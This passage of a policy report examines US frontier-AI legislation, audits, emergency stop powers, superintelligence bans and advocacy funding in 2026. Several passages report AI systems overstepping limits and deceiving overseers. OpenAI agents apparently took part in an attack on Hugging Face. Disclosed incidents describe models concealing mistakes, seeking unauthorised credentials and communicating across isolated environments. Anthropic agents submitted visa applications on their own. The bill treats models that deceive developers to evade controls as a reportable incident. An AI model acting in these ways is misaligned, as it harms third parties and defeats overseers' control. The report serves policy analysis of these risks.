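| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Emergency power to stop a model | Not listed | Yes |

An AI safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill partly addresses that complaint through faster reporting and the emergency power. It is weaker on whistleblowers and CAISI, although Congress could still deal with either in another bill.

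Trahan then began a second rewrite. On 19 November she released a summary in which state laws stricter than the federal one would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes, and by 29 November Trahan had not released the full text. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

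### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Whistleblower protection is the least demanding rule for labs, because it only forbids them to punish people for speaking out. The AI Policy Network lobbies for it, and the Center for AI Policy, which has since closed, drafted a bill on it. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and won a House seat in November, also includes it in his plans, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

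Under the June draft, an employee or contractor punished for lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law could get the job back, with double back pay and damages. The protection covers only reports of violations, so an engineer who warned that a legal training run was reckless would have no claim. It would cover more warnings if the law gave labs more duties. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident in confidence, but it doesn't forbid the employer to retaliate.

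Incident reporting puts the duty on the company. The bill defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

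The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A forum post on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that three of the four reporting triggers require no actual harm. Regulators would therefore hear about near misses, which can reveal a weakness before anybody is hurt.

The 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't help with incidents the developer hasn't noticed. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took until 20 July to discover its agents' probable role. Its report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.

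OpenAI might also have argued that it didn't need to report at all, because the bill never defines "loss of control". Vague terms like this have caused trouble before. In its commentary on a plan for compulsory AI testing, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still hadn't decided which incidents companies must report.

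The Under Secretary would keep the reports confidential, but would share them with state attorneys general who asked to receive them and give Congress a yearly summary without company names. Officials could notice when several labs have the same problem, but customers would not learn which labs to avoid.

### Government testing and money for CAISI

Government testing lets officials assess a model without relying on what the company knows or admits about it. CAISI already does some testing under voluntary agreements. Two days before the June draft came out, the White House issued an executive order asking labs for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

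The draft would have strengthened CAISI and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. CAISI's tasks would have included evaluating AI systems and writing voluntary security standards. The $100 million a year would have been small compared with the labs' budgets. Over three years it comes to $300 million, which is 3% of the $10 billion or more that a single "very large" developer spends on AI in the same period.

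The FRONTIER Act as introduced doesn't require government testing before a model is released. A developer would have to publish its own risk assessments before or when it releases a model, so officials could receive the details on the same day as customers. The Under Secretary would also have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, but the bill authorises no new money for the staff to write them.

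The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act goes further on testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but assigns testing to the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to handling secrets. Developers would have to join a testing programme and give the department a model's code, weights and training data on request. Developers that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress, including options for handling superintelligence, such as nationalisation.

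A developer that refuses the tests breaks that law, but one whose model fails them could still sell it unless Congress later gave the department the power to prevent the sale. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar gap in the plan it reviewed, under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. How well such a rule works depends on the agency's staff, which is why advocates spend so much effort on CAISI's budget.

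Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government require a safety review before it buys an AI model. This needs less new authority than regulating developers directly, since any buyer can set conditions. A lab that wants federal contracts would probably not build a separate, less safe model for everyone else, so the benefits could reach other users. But a lab could decline to sell to the government, and the review would not cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

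Like the Center for AI Policy's audits, all of these tests can find only the dangers that testers know how to look for. They can also come too late. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, and a check at the point of sale does nothing about accidents inside the lab.

### Outside audits

Encode campaigns for audits of AI companies as well as their models. The Future of Life Institute wants such audits for the most advanced systems, along with licences. The FRONTIER Act includes two kinds of audit with different purposes.

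Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they are following their own frameworks. The company would choose and pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. This would make voluntary promises harder to ignore, since breaking the framework could cost up to $1 million a day. Companies could still change their promises. Anthropic, for example, could still have dropped its pledge to pause, provided it published a justification within 30 days and the new text met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

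Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", or IVO, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Each assessment would go through four steps:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes.
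3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the main findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes the report with sensitive parts removed.

The verifier would see unredacted records and examine models that the lab uses only internally. This access would address Green-Lowe's complaint that outside evaluators see only what a company chooses to show them. If the verifier learned that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so.

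A verifier would need some standard for "good enough", and the one in the bill is a comparison of costs and benefits. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. In its simplest form the test is:

anticipated benefits > chance of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

Suppose a model is likely to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Many people would not accept that risk, particularly if the developer and its customers received most of the benefits while everyone else shared the danger. The formula is even less useful for human extinction, which has no agreed monetary value. Verifiers would have to choose their own methods, and the Under Secretary would approve them when granting a licence.

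Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, sees an advantage in leaving the methods open. Competing verifiers could improve them as the science advanced, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work turned out badly. Competition can also lower standards, because developers choose their verifier and may prefer a lenient one. Rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created risky securities paid for the ratings. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent. But it also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence.

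The bill is also unclear about what follows a bad report. It would fine a developer for refusing access or failing to respond, but it lists no penalty for refusing to make the recommended fixes. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is required. Without such rules, a company could reply that it planned to do very little, receive a highly critical opinion and carry on. It would risk only bad publicity unless the danger became an emergency.

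### The power to stop a release

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. It would normally apply to modified copies of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by renaming the model.

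The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes orders in two stages. A provisional order can take effect at once, without warning if the danger is too close, and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

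If a developer waited until the tenth day to ask for a hearing and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to issue the final order before the provisional one lapsed. This time limit protects companies from an open-ended suspension, but it leaves little time for a department that might be studying the model for the first time.

When the Secretary could use this power depends on the word "imminent", which the bill defines only as "present or impending". On a broad reading, any material risk that exists today is present, so the Secretary could act early. A court might well expect something closer to an emergency. Fathom seems to read the bill that way, because it wants the government to be able to push companies to fix known gaps earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A verifier that thought a model posed an imminent risk would have to tell the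 Secretary within 72 hours.

The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who used another law for that purpose could lose in court. This restriction would prevent improvised or politically motivated bans, but it would leave nobody else to act if the Secretary of Commerce was slow or unwilling.

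Other proposals would give more parties the power to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans an AI Kill Switch Act that would require companies to stay technically able to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

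An emergency power lets a developer release a model unless an official objects in time, while a licensing law like the one the Center for AI Policy proposed makes the developer wait for approval. Licensing would hold back more models that officials haven't had time to understand, but it would also delay harmless ones. Neither helps much if a model becomes dangerous inside the lab before anyone asks for permission, or if someone has already published its weights, since officials can't recall every copy.

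### A ban on building superintelligence

MIRI and PauseAI US want to stop the development of superintelligence rather than license it. The federal bill closest to their position is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored it, reportedly plans another bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

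A ban needs a definition that a court can apply. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria in the Sanders–Casar bill include whether a system can speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Existing models already do the first two to some extent, as the automated alignment research and the attack on Hugging Face showed. Depending on how the criteria combine, the ban could cover much more than superintelligence in the usual sense. Its supporters might welcome that, since a ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would be too late.

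An American ban would not bind labs abroad, so MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote an international one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a model:

- above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden
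- between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need to declare the training and accept monitoring
- below 10^22, they are free to carry on.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, so labs could no longer train a new model on the scale of GPT-4. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

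To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would go on a register and into a monitored facility, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory. The number 16 makes sense when one works out how long such a group would need, again at half speed:

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 125,000,000 seconds, or about four years

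A hidden group just under the limit would therefore take years to break the ban. A hundred such groups could do it in about two weeks if their owners could link them without losing much speed. The coalition would need intelligence services and surprise inspections to find them, and it would encourage whistleblowers.

Limits on computing power become less effective as training methods improve, so the agreement would also forbid research that makes training much more efficient or leads directly towards superintelligence. This may be the hardest part to enforce, because a few researchers with a good idea are easier to hide than a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. The ban would also make some ordinary computer science illegal, which would restrict researchers much more than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

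Countries that broke the rules, or refused to join and built dangerous systems anyway, would face rising pressure, which would begin with measures such as sanctions and could end with sabotage or military force against their AI facilities. MIRI draws the red line at chips, as in its alternative to MAIM, and at the size of training runs, but the plan would still depend on governments being willing to risk a conflict over a data centre. The Technical Governance Team believes its plan would prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but accepts that new methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

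### Voluntary promises and the case for light regulation

The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The firms promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no one can enforce it in court.

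Both the accord and the FRONTIER Act would have outsiders check the labs, but under the accord no law sets minimum standards for the auditor or fines a company that breaks its commitments. The accord took effect immediately, while the bill was still waiting for a hearing. Its effect will depend on what the companies publish. Advocates have likewise asked for details of the administration's voluntary framework for government testing. Outsiders can't judge such a framework without knowing which models officials test, how long they have to test them, and what a company does when officials find a serious fault.

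Supporters of light regulation think going much beyond this would do more harm than good. Libertarians at the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, have long argued that existing laws already deal with many harms from AI, and that the cost of complying with new ones falls hardest on small companies. Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in March 2026 that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reports.

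The objection about small companies is weak against the FRONTIER Act, because few firms can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations and the most expensive duties apply only to those spending billions. It is stronger against MIRI's agreement, because its limits would apply to any laboratory with a few dozen advanced chips.

Existing law covers some harms. Hacking is a crime, and people can sue a company whose carelessness injures them. But criminal law usually requires that a person meant to do wrong, and there may be no such person when AI agents break into a company on their own initiative. The Los Angeles Times column makes this point about the Hugging Face attack, which it says might have amounted to a string of felonies if a human had done it. Two bills, one from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy and the other from Trahan, would let people sue the developers or operators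 of AI agents over hacking. Lawsuits can compensate victims of an attack like that one, and the fear of being sued may make labs more careful, but lawsuits are much less useful after a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

Some of the industry accepts the milder demands. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both the large developers and the safety advocates. Those rules are therefore the most likely to pass, but a company may support a rule partly because it would have to change little to comply. Most large labs already publish risk frameworks, but no lab can stop a competitor from releasing a dangerous model.

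## How does this work differ from safety research in labs and universities?

Advocates who ask Congress for rules on frontier models have seldom tested those models themselves. They use evidence from labs, universities and independent evaluators to make requests that an official can grant or refuse. Researchers start from a question about a model or method, and may spend months learning that their first idea was wrong. The table describes typical cases, and many people don't fit neatly into one column.

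| | Advocacy | Lab research | Academic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What should the government require or forbid? | How does our next model behave, and can we make it safer? | Is a claim about AI true, and how widely does it hold? |
| Output | Draft bills, letters, testimony, polls | Safeguards, internal tests, safety reports on new models, some papers | Papers, data, code |
| Audience | Lawmakers, aides, agencies, voters | Colleagues and executives, then customers and the public | Other researchers |
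| Standard of evidence | Enough to persuade an official and survive an opponent's reply | Enough to decide on a safeguard or a release | Methods that other researchers can examine and repeat |
| Speed | Hours for a statement, years for a law | Days to months, under pressure from release dates | Months to years |
| Access to models | Public versions | Unreleased models, training data, internal records | Mostly public versions |
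| Incentives | Keeping funders, supporters and access to officials | Pay, company shares, the company's lead over rivals | Publications, grants, reputation |
| Measure of success | A changed law or agency decision | Safer behaviour in a model that people use | A result that others confirm and build on |

Policy groups can respond to events faster than academic researchers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) posted nine items on its news page between 9 and 24 September 2026, including a poll, two coalition letters and its support for several bills. On 12 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to independent evaluators, and ARI called the same day for the government to make such promises enforceable. An academic study of how the promises worked out would take at least a year, and Congress might already have voted by then.

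Advocates also have to act on weaker evidence. A researcher can report that a question is still open, but lawmakers must either pass a bill or leave things as they are, and both choices carry risks. It can therefore be reasonable to ask for a precaution before scientists agree. But an advocate may pick the findings that help her and drop the caveats, and a busy aide is unlikely to notice. Some of the evidence that advocates produce themselves informs candidates about voters' views, not about AI itself. ARI's September poll, for example, found that voters in both parties reject the idea that AI safety is a "hoax".

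### Anthropic counts from the inside

Policy organisations, labs and universities have all studied how much AI research is now done by AI systems. If AI did most of it, models might improve faster than evaluators could test them or regulators could write rules. People call this recursive self-improvement, but the labs disagree about what the term covers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Some use it whenever AI contributes to improving a model, and others only when AI does so fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that the weaker kind has gone on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next.

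Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic published such evidence in September 2026, in what it calls its R&D Automation Index. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means taking it from a general instruction to a finished result, while a human mainly reviews and approves the work. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* adds that 90% of the company's research and development involves Claude in some way, and that about 30,000 AI agents are at work there at any given time.

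Only Anthropic has the records behind these figures, so outsiders could not have produced them and can't check them. Anthropic's post on the index notes that the company used its own models to make the ratings. If those models are too generous to Claude, the true share is lower. A steady bias of that kind would distort the 26% more than it would distort the growth since February. Anthropic presented the figures as a reason for more scrutiny, but it also sells Claude and benefits when Claude looks capable.

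The index also doesn't say how much faster the research goes. Suppose that the 26% is a share of working time, that Claude does its part instantly, and that everything else takes as long as before. Then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

Research would go about a third faster, which is far from an explosion. The real figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, since people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI similarly calls its own figures on coding and experiments easy to measure but hard to interpret. Researchers will spend more and more of their time on the tasks that AI does worst, and the supply of computing power also limits progress.

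### Academics test from the outside

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can answer a research question that has no score to improve, which is the part of research that is hardest to automate. Most earlier tests gave agents such a score. The research team includes academics at Princeton and staff of the UK AI Security Institute.

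They called their method a "shadow evaluation", and it works as follows:

1. Find a good paper that its authors have submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so that an agent can't look up the findings.
2. Give the agent the paper's main question, with no hints about promising approaches.
3. Let it work for six days with $3,000 of access to an AI model, extra computing power for experiments, and the open web.
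4. Ask the paper's original authors to grade the result as they would grade a conference submission.

They did this for two papers, one about how to control the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the first agent's paper got a 2 and the second agent's got a 1.

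The engineering went much better. The agents surveyed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to step in for only one software bug. But the agents showed poor judgement. They dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When asked for criticism, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent changed direction after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their budget for the AI model unspent.

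Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, along with predictions that twelve of them had made before seeing any results. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%. Nearly all of those who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Readers can use the predictions to see which findings surprised the team, whereas Anthropic's index came with nothing comparable.

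The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, had their own approach to the question, and had helped write the study. The team repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so they are less likely to be due to one model or its software. Newer models were available by the time the team published, and it planned to test those next.

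The two results are more compatible than they seem to be, because Anthropic counted all kinds of research and engineering, including tasks that people had chosen and would check, while Kirgis and colleagues asked agents to manage a whole project. Chen and colleagues' agents, which repaired known faults in small models, also succeeded at tasks with a clear score. Nobody outside the labs knows how much of the work on a frontier model needs open-ended judgement. If most of that work consists of improving measurable scores, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up a great deal.

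### Advocates turn the question into a duty

In October 2026, ARI proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 26 October 2026). The proposal was timely because President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and given it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

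ARI had already described such a duty in August, a month before Anthropic's index appeared. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), companies that train models with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training would report every quarter on the automation of their research. They would also have to report any important change between quarterly reports within four business days. ARI copied this arrangement from the rules for public companies' reports to investors.

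The reports would rest on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. A company's own estimates could only supplement these figures, and an index rated by a lab's own models would probably count as such an estimate. The company would also have to show that people still meaningfully oversee the work, for example by reporting what share of the AI's output humans had examined and whether supervisors receive too much output to assess properly.

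This proposal doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's 26% is accurate or whether agents can do open-ended research. ARI argues that people disagree about whether automation will lead to runaway progress or stall, and that the government should see the evidence as it comes in. This is a sound way to use uncertain research, because a duty to report can be useful in either case. But the proposal adds no new knowledge about AI today, and it raises a problem that researchers could leave alone. A lab that must report a "material change" needs to know what counts as one, and ARI leaves many of the measurement rules to a regulator.

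Other advocates draw stronger conclusions from the same research. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that Anthropic's charts show its research "becoming closer and closer to fully autonomous". The charts show a steep rise, but in work that people still supervise, and experiments by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the remaining steps could be the hardest. Aguirre also called the pursuit of self-improving AI "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", a judgement about risk that measurements of current automation cannot confirm.

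Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe the new disclosure and audit rules in Lori Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act as applying to AI systems that help build new models "with little human involvement". A court would need to know how much involvement counts as "little". If the final text covered only full autonomy, labs might have nothing to report, since OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". If it covered any use of AI, it would apply to about 90% of Anthropic's research and development. ARI's design partly avoids this problem because labs would report the amount of autonomous work, however small or large.

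There is no public evidence that ARI's proposal caused Trahan's change. She could have found the idea elsewhere. OpenAI had already named early signs of self-improvement as a concern in its June blueprint for a federal framework, and think tanks were also writing about it. A statement from her office, or shared wording once the full text is out, would be better evidence than the order of events.

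### Evaluators, government testers and policy teams

Technical governance research studies how a rule would work in practice, the kind of question ARI left open. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) addressed the measurement question in March, six months before Anthropic's index. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines California's choices in implementing its frontier AI law. MIRI's Technical Governance Team works on how to verify a halt, and the location test for chips belongs to the same field.

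This work resembles academic research in its methods and advocacy in its purpose. It also has to support rules that withstand attempts to get around them. A measure of automation may be accurate when companies have no reason to misreport it, but useless once they can avoid regulation by reporting less. Some of the funding and partnerships come from groups that take a position on the policies being studied. In August the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026) announced an $875,000 research initiative on controlling self-improving AI, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on the same subject. Such ties are a good reason to publish the methods, though they don't make the findings wrong.

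Independent evaluators such as METR supply facts that neither the labs nor the advocates can credibly supply alone. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. It also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that length was "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Evaluators can therefore fall behind even when a lab cooperates, and they depend on the lab for access to unreleased models. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have.

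Government testers have public money and some official standing, but they may need the labs' permission too. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cites agreements that CAISI signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models for national security risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its findings, including in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers leading models released between 2022 and October 2025 and describes what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. The report gives officials information about models from several companies, but only after those models have been released.

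The labs' policy teams do much the same work as advocates, but for a company. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has sent to members of Congress. The bill shares much with ARI's blueprint, including published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. The two differ mainly in who can stop a model and how quickly.

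| | Anthropic's draft bill | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge in Washington, at the request of the Commerce Department | Senior officials named in the law |
| When it takes effect | After the judge agrees | At once, lapsing after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it |
| Grounds | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Present or imminent severe harm |
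| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to set stricter rules |

Anthropic's draft would keep a model in use while the government makes its case for stopping it. ARI's plan would let the government stop the model first and make its case afterwards, which protects the public better in an emergency but costs a company more if the officials are wrong. On 19 October ARI objected to the draft's safety standards, its checks on companies and its effect on state laws. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that labs might pay their own evaluators. Under ARI's plan, labs would also pay for outside verification, but through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one lab. Anthropic told its critics that it had argued openly for these policies since June.

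### Evidence, methods and access

Advocates depend on researchers for methods as well as facts. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint rely on things that don't exist yet, including ways to evaluate severe risks, measures of self-improvement and loss of control, and a body of certified assessors. It expects building them to take several years. If a law takes effect first, companies could technically comply by running tests that reveal little, and the public might think the problem is solved.

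Researchers often need the law to get information from AI companies. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, points out that much of the best information on automated AI research never leaves the companies. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the smaller model's 81-page safety report. An outside report on the labs' work towards self-improving AI appeared in October, and *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) called it a rare look inside.

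ARI's proposed reporting duty would only partly help academics. Companies would file confidentially with officials, who would see much more than universities could. The public would get summaries on safety and oversight and a yearly report without the details. This would protect trade secrets and might keep useful techniques from foreign competitors, but independent researchers couldn't check whether the regulator had understood the figures.

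Congress can also pay for research. In the autumn, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, and Josh Harder, a California Democrat, introduced the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act to advance research on how to establish that AI systems are reliable. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI. It also proposes that CAISI help lead a consortium on verification technology, which would make compliance with later rules easier to check.

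Some people who share the advocates' worry would still wait to set safety standards. The policy essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* appeared in February 2026, soon after OpenAI said that an early version of a model had helped to build the final one. It describes society as relying mostly on faith in the labs, yet it opposes safety standards for now because policymakers might design them badly. That objection applies more to detailed technical standards than to a duty to disclose, which could show policymakers what a good standard would need to cover.

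### The case for working in a lab

Many safety researchers think a lab is the best place to reduce risk, because people there decide how to train a model and when to release it. A safeguard in a widely used model protects millions of users at once, without new legislation. Labs also have more computing power. Anthropic devotes between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task, which no university could match.

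Lab staff can also find problems that outsiders would miss. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they weren't allowed to have, and communicated between environments that were supposed to be isolated. An academic testing the public version of a model through a paid account would probably not have found any of these.

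The reply is that the company decides what happens next. OpenAI published the incidents voluntarily and could stop doing so. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which shows that a lab can also take back a firmer promise while its rivals carry on, and better research inside the lab won't change that.

Miranda Bogen led responsible AI strategy at Meta, where she worked on measuring and reducing bias, and now heads the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she says that outside testers can't change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools". She and her co-authors also warn that companies could capture the process and use regulation to keep smaller rivals out. Advocates face this risk too, since a group that wants a bill to pass has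 a reason to accept the version that large labs prefer, and OpenAI already supports the FRONTIER Act.

The choice between the two kinds of work is less stark than this argument suggests. A researcher who wants to delay a release has to persuade executives who are worried about competitors, and her case is stronger if the release could break the law. Government pressure can also give a lab's engineers safety work to do. During testing between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said the government immediately told the company to help those affected repair their systems and to prevent another incident. He also said his task force was considering whether to make reports of such incidents compulsory.

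## Who pays for the advocacy, and is it nonpartisan and independent?

A lab's policy team openly works for the company that pays it. Advocacy groups say they work for the public, but much of their money comes from a few wealthy donors, some of whom have a stake in AI companies. Anthropic, an AI company, also gave directly in 2026. It announced in July that it had donated a total of $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and that none of the money could go towards influencing an election (Anthropic, 2026). Such conditions matter because US law treats lobbying, public education and campaign spending very differently.

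### What the law allows

Tax law bars 501(c)(3) charities from taking part in political campaigns, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI US therefore can't endorse candidates. They can lobby, but by default lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of their activities. *Lobbying* (2026), a guide by the law firm Venable, calls this test vague. Lawyers generally take the limit to be about 5% of a charity's activities, according to MultiState, a firm that advises on state politics.

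Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead, under section 501(h) of the tax code. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale.

| Yearly spending on charitable purposes | Lobbying allowed without tax |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000, plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000, plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
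| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000, plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

As an illustration, a charity that spent $6.5 million a year could lobby with:

$225,000 + 5% × ($6,500,000 − $1,500,000) = $475,000

The charity's $475,000 lobbying limit is about 7% of its budget. At most a quarter of that limit, or $118,750, could pay for grassroots lobbying. If the charity spent $575,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the extra $100,000, and if it kept overspending for four years, it could lose its tax exemption. The largest charities can spend the smallest share of their budgets on lobbying, because the limit is $1 million whether a charity spends $17 million or $170 million. Volunteers' unpaid work doesn't count towards the limit, which would help a group like PauseAI US if it chose this test.

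A 501(c)(4) isn't subject to the limit on lobbying by charities, and it can also spend money on elections as long as that isn't its main activity. But it has more difficulty raising money, partly because donors can't deduct their gifts. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar, giving $100,000 to a charity costs her $65,000, while giving the same amount to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $100,000. Tax law therefore makes research cheaper to fund than lobbying. Foundations, corporate matching schemes and the charitable accounts that many rich donors use often can't give to a 501(c)(4). Former Center for AI Policy staff estimate that this rules out about 38% of American giving.

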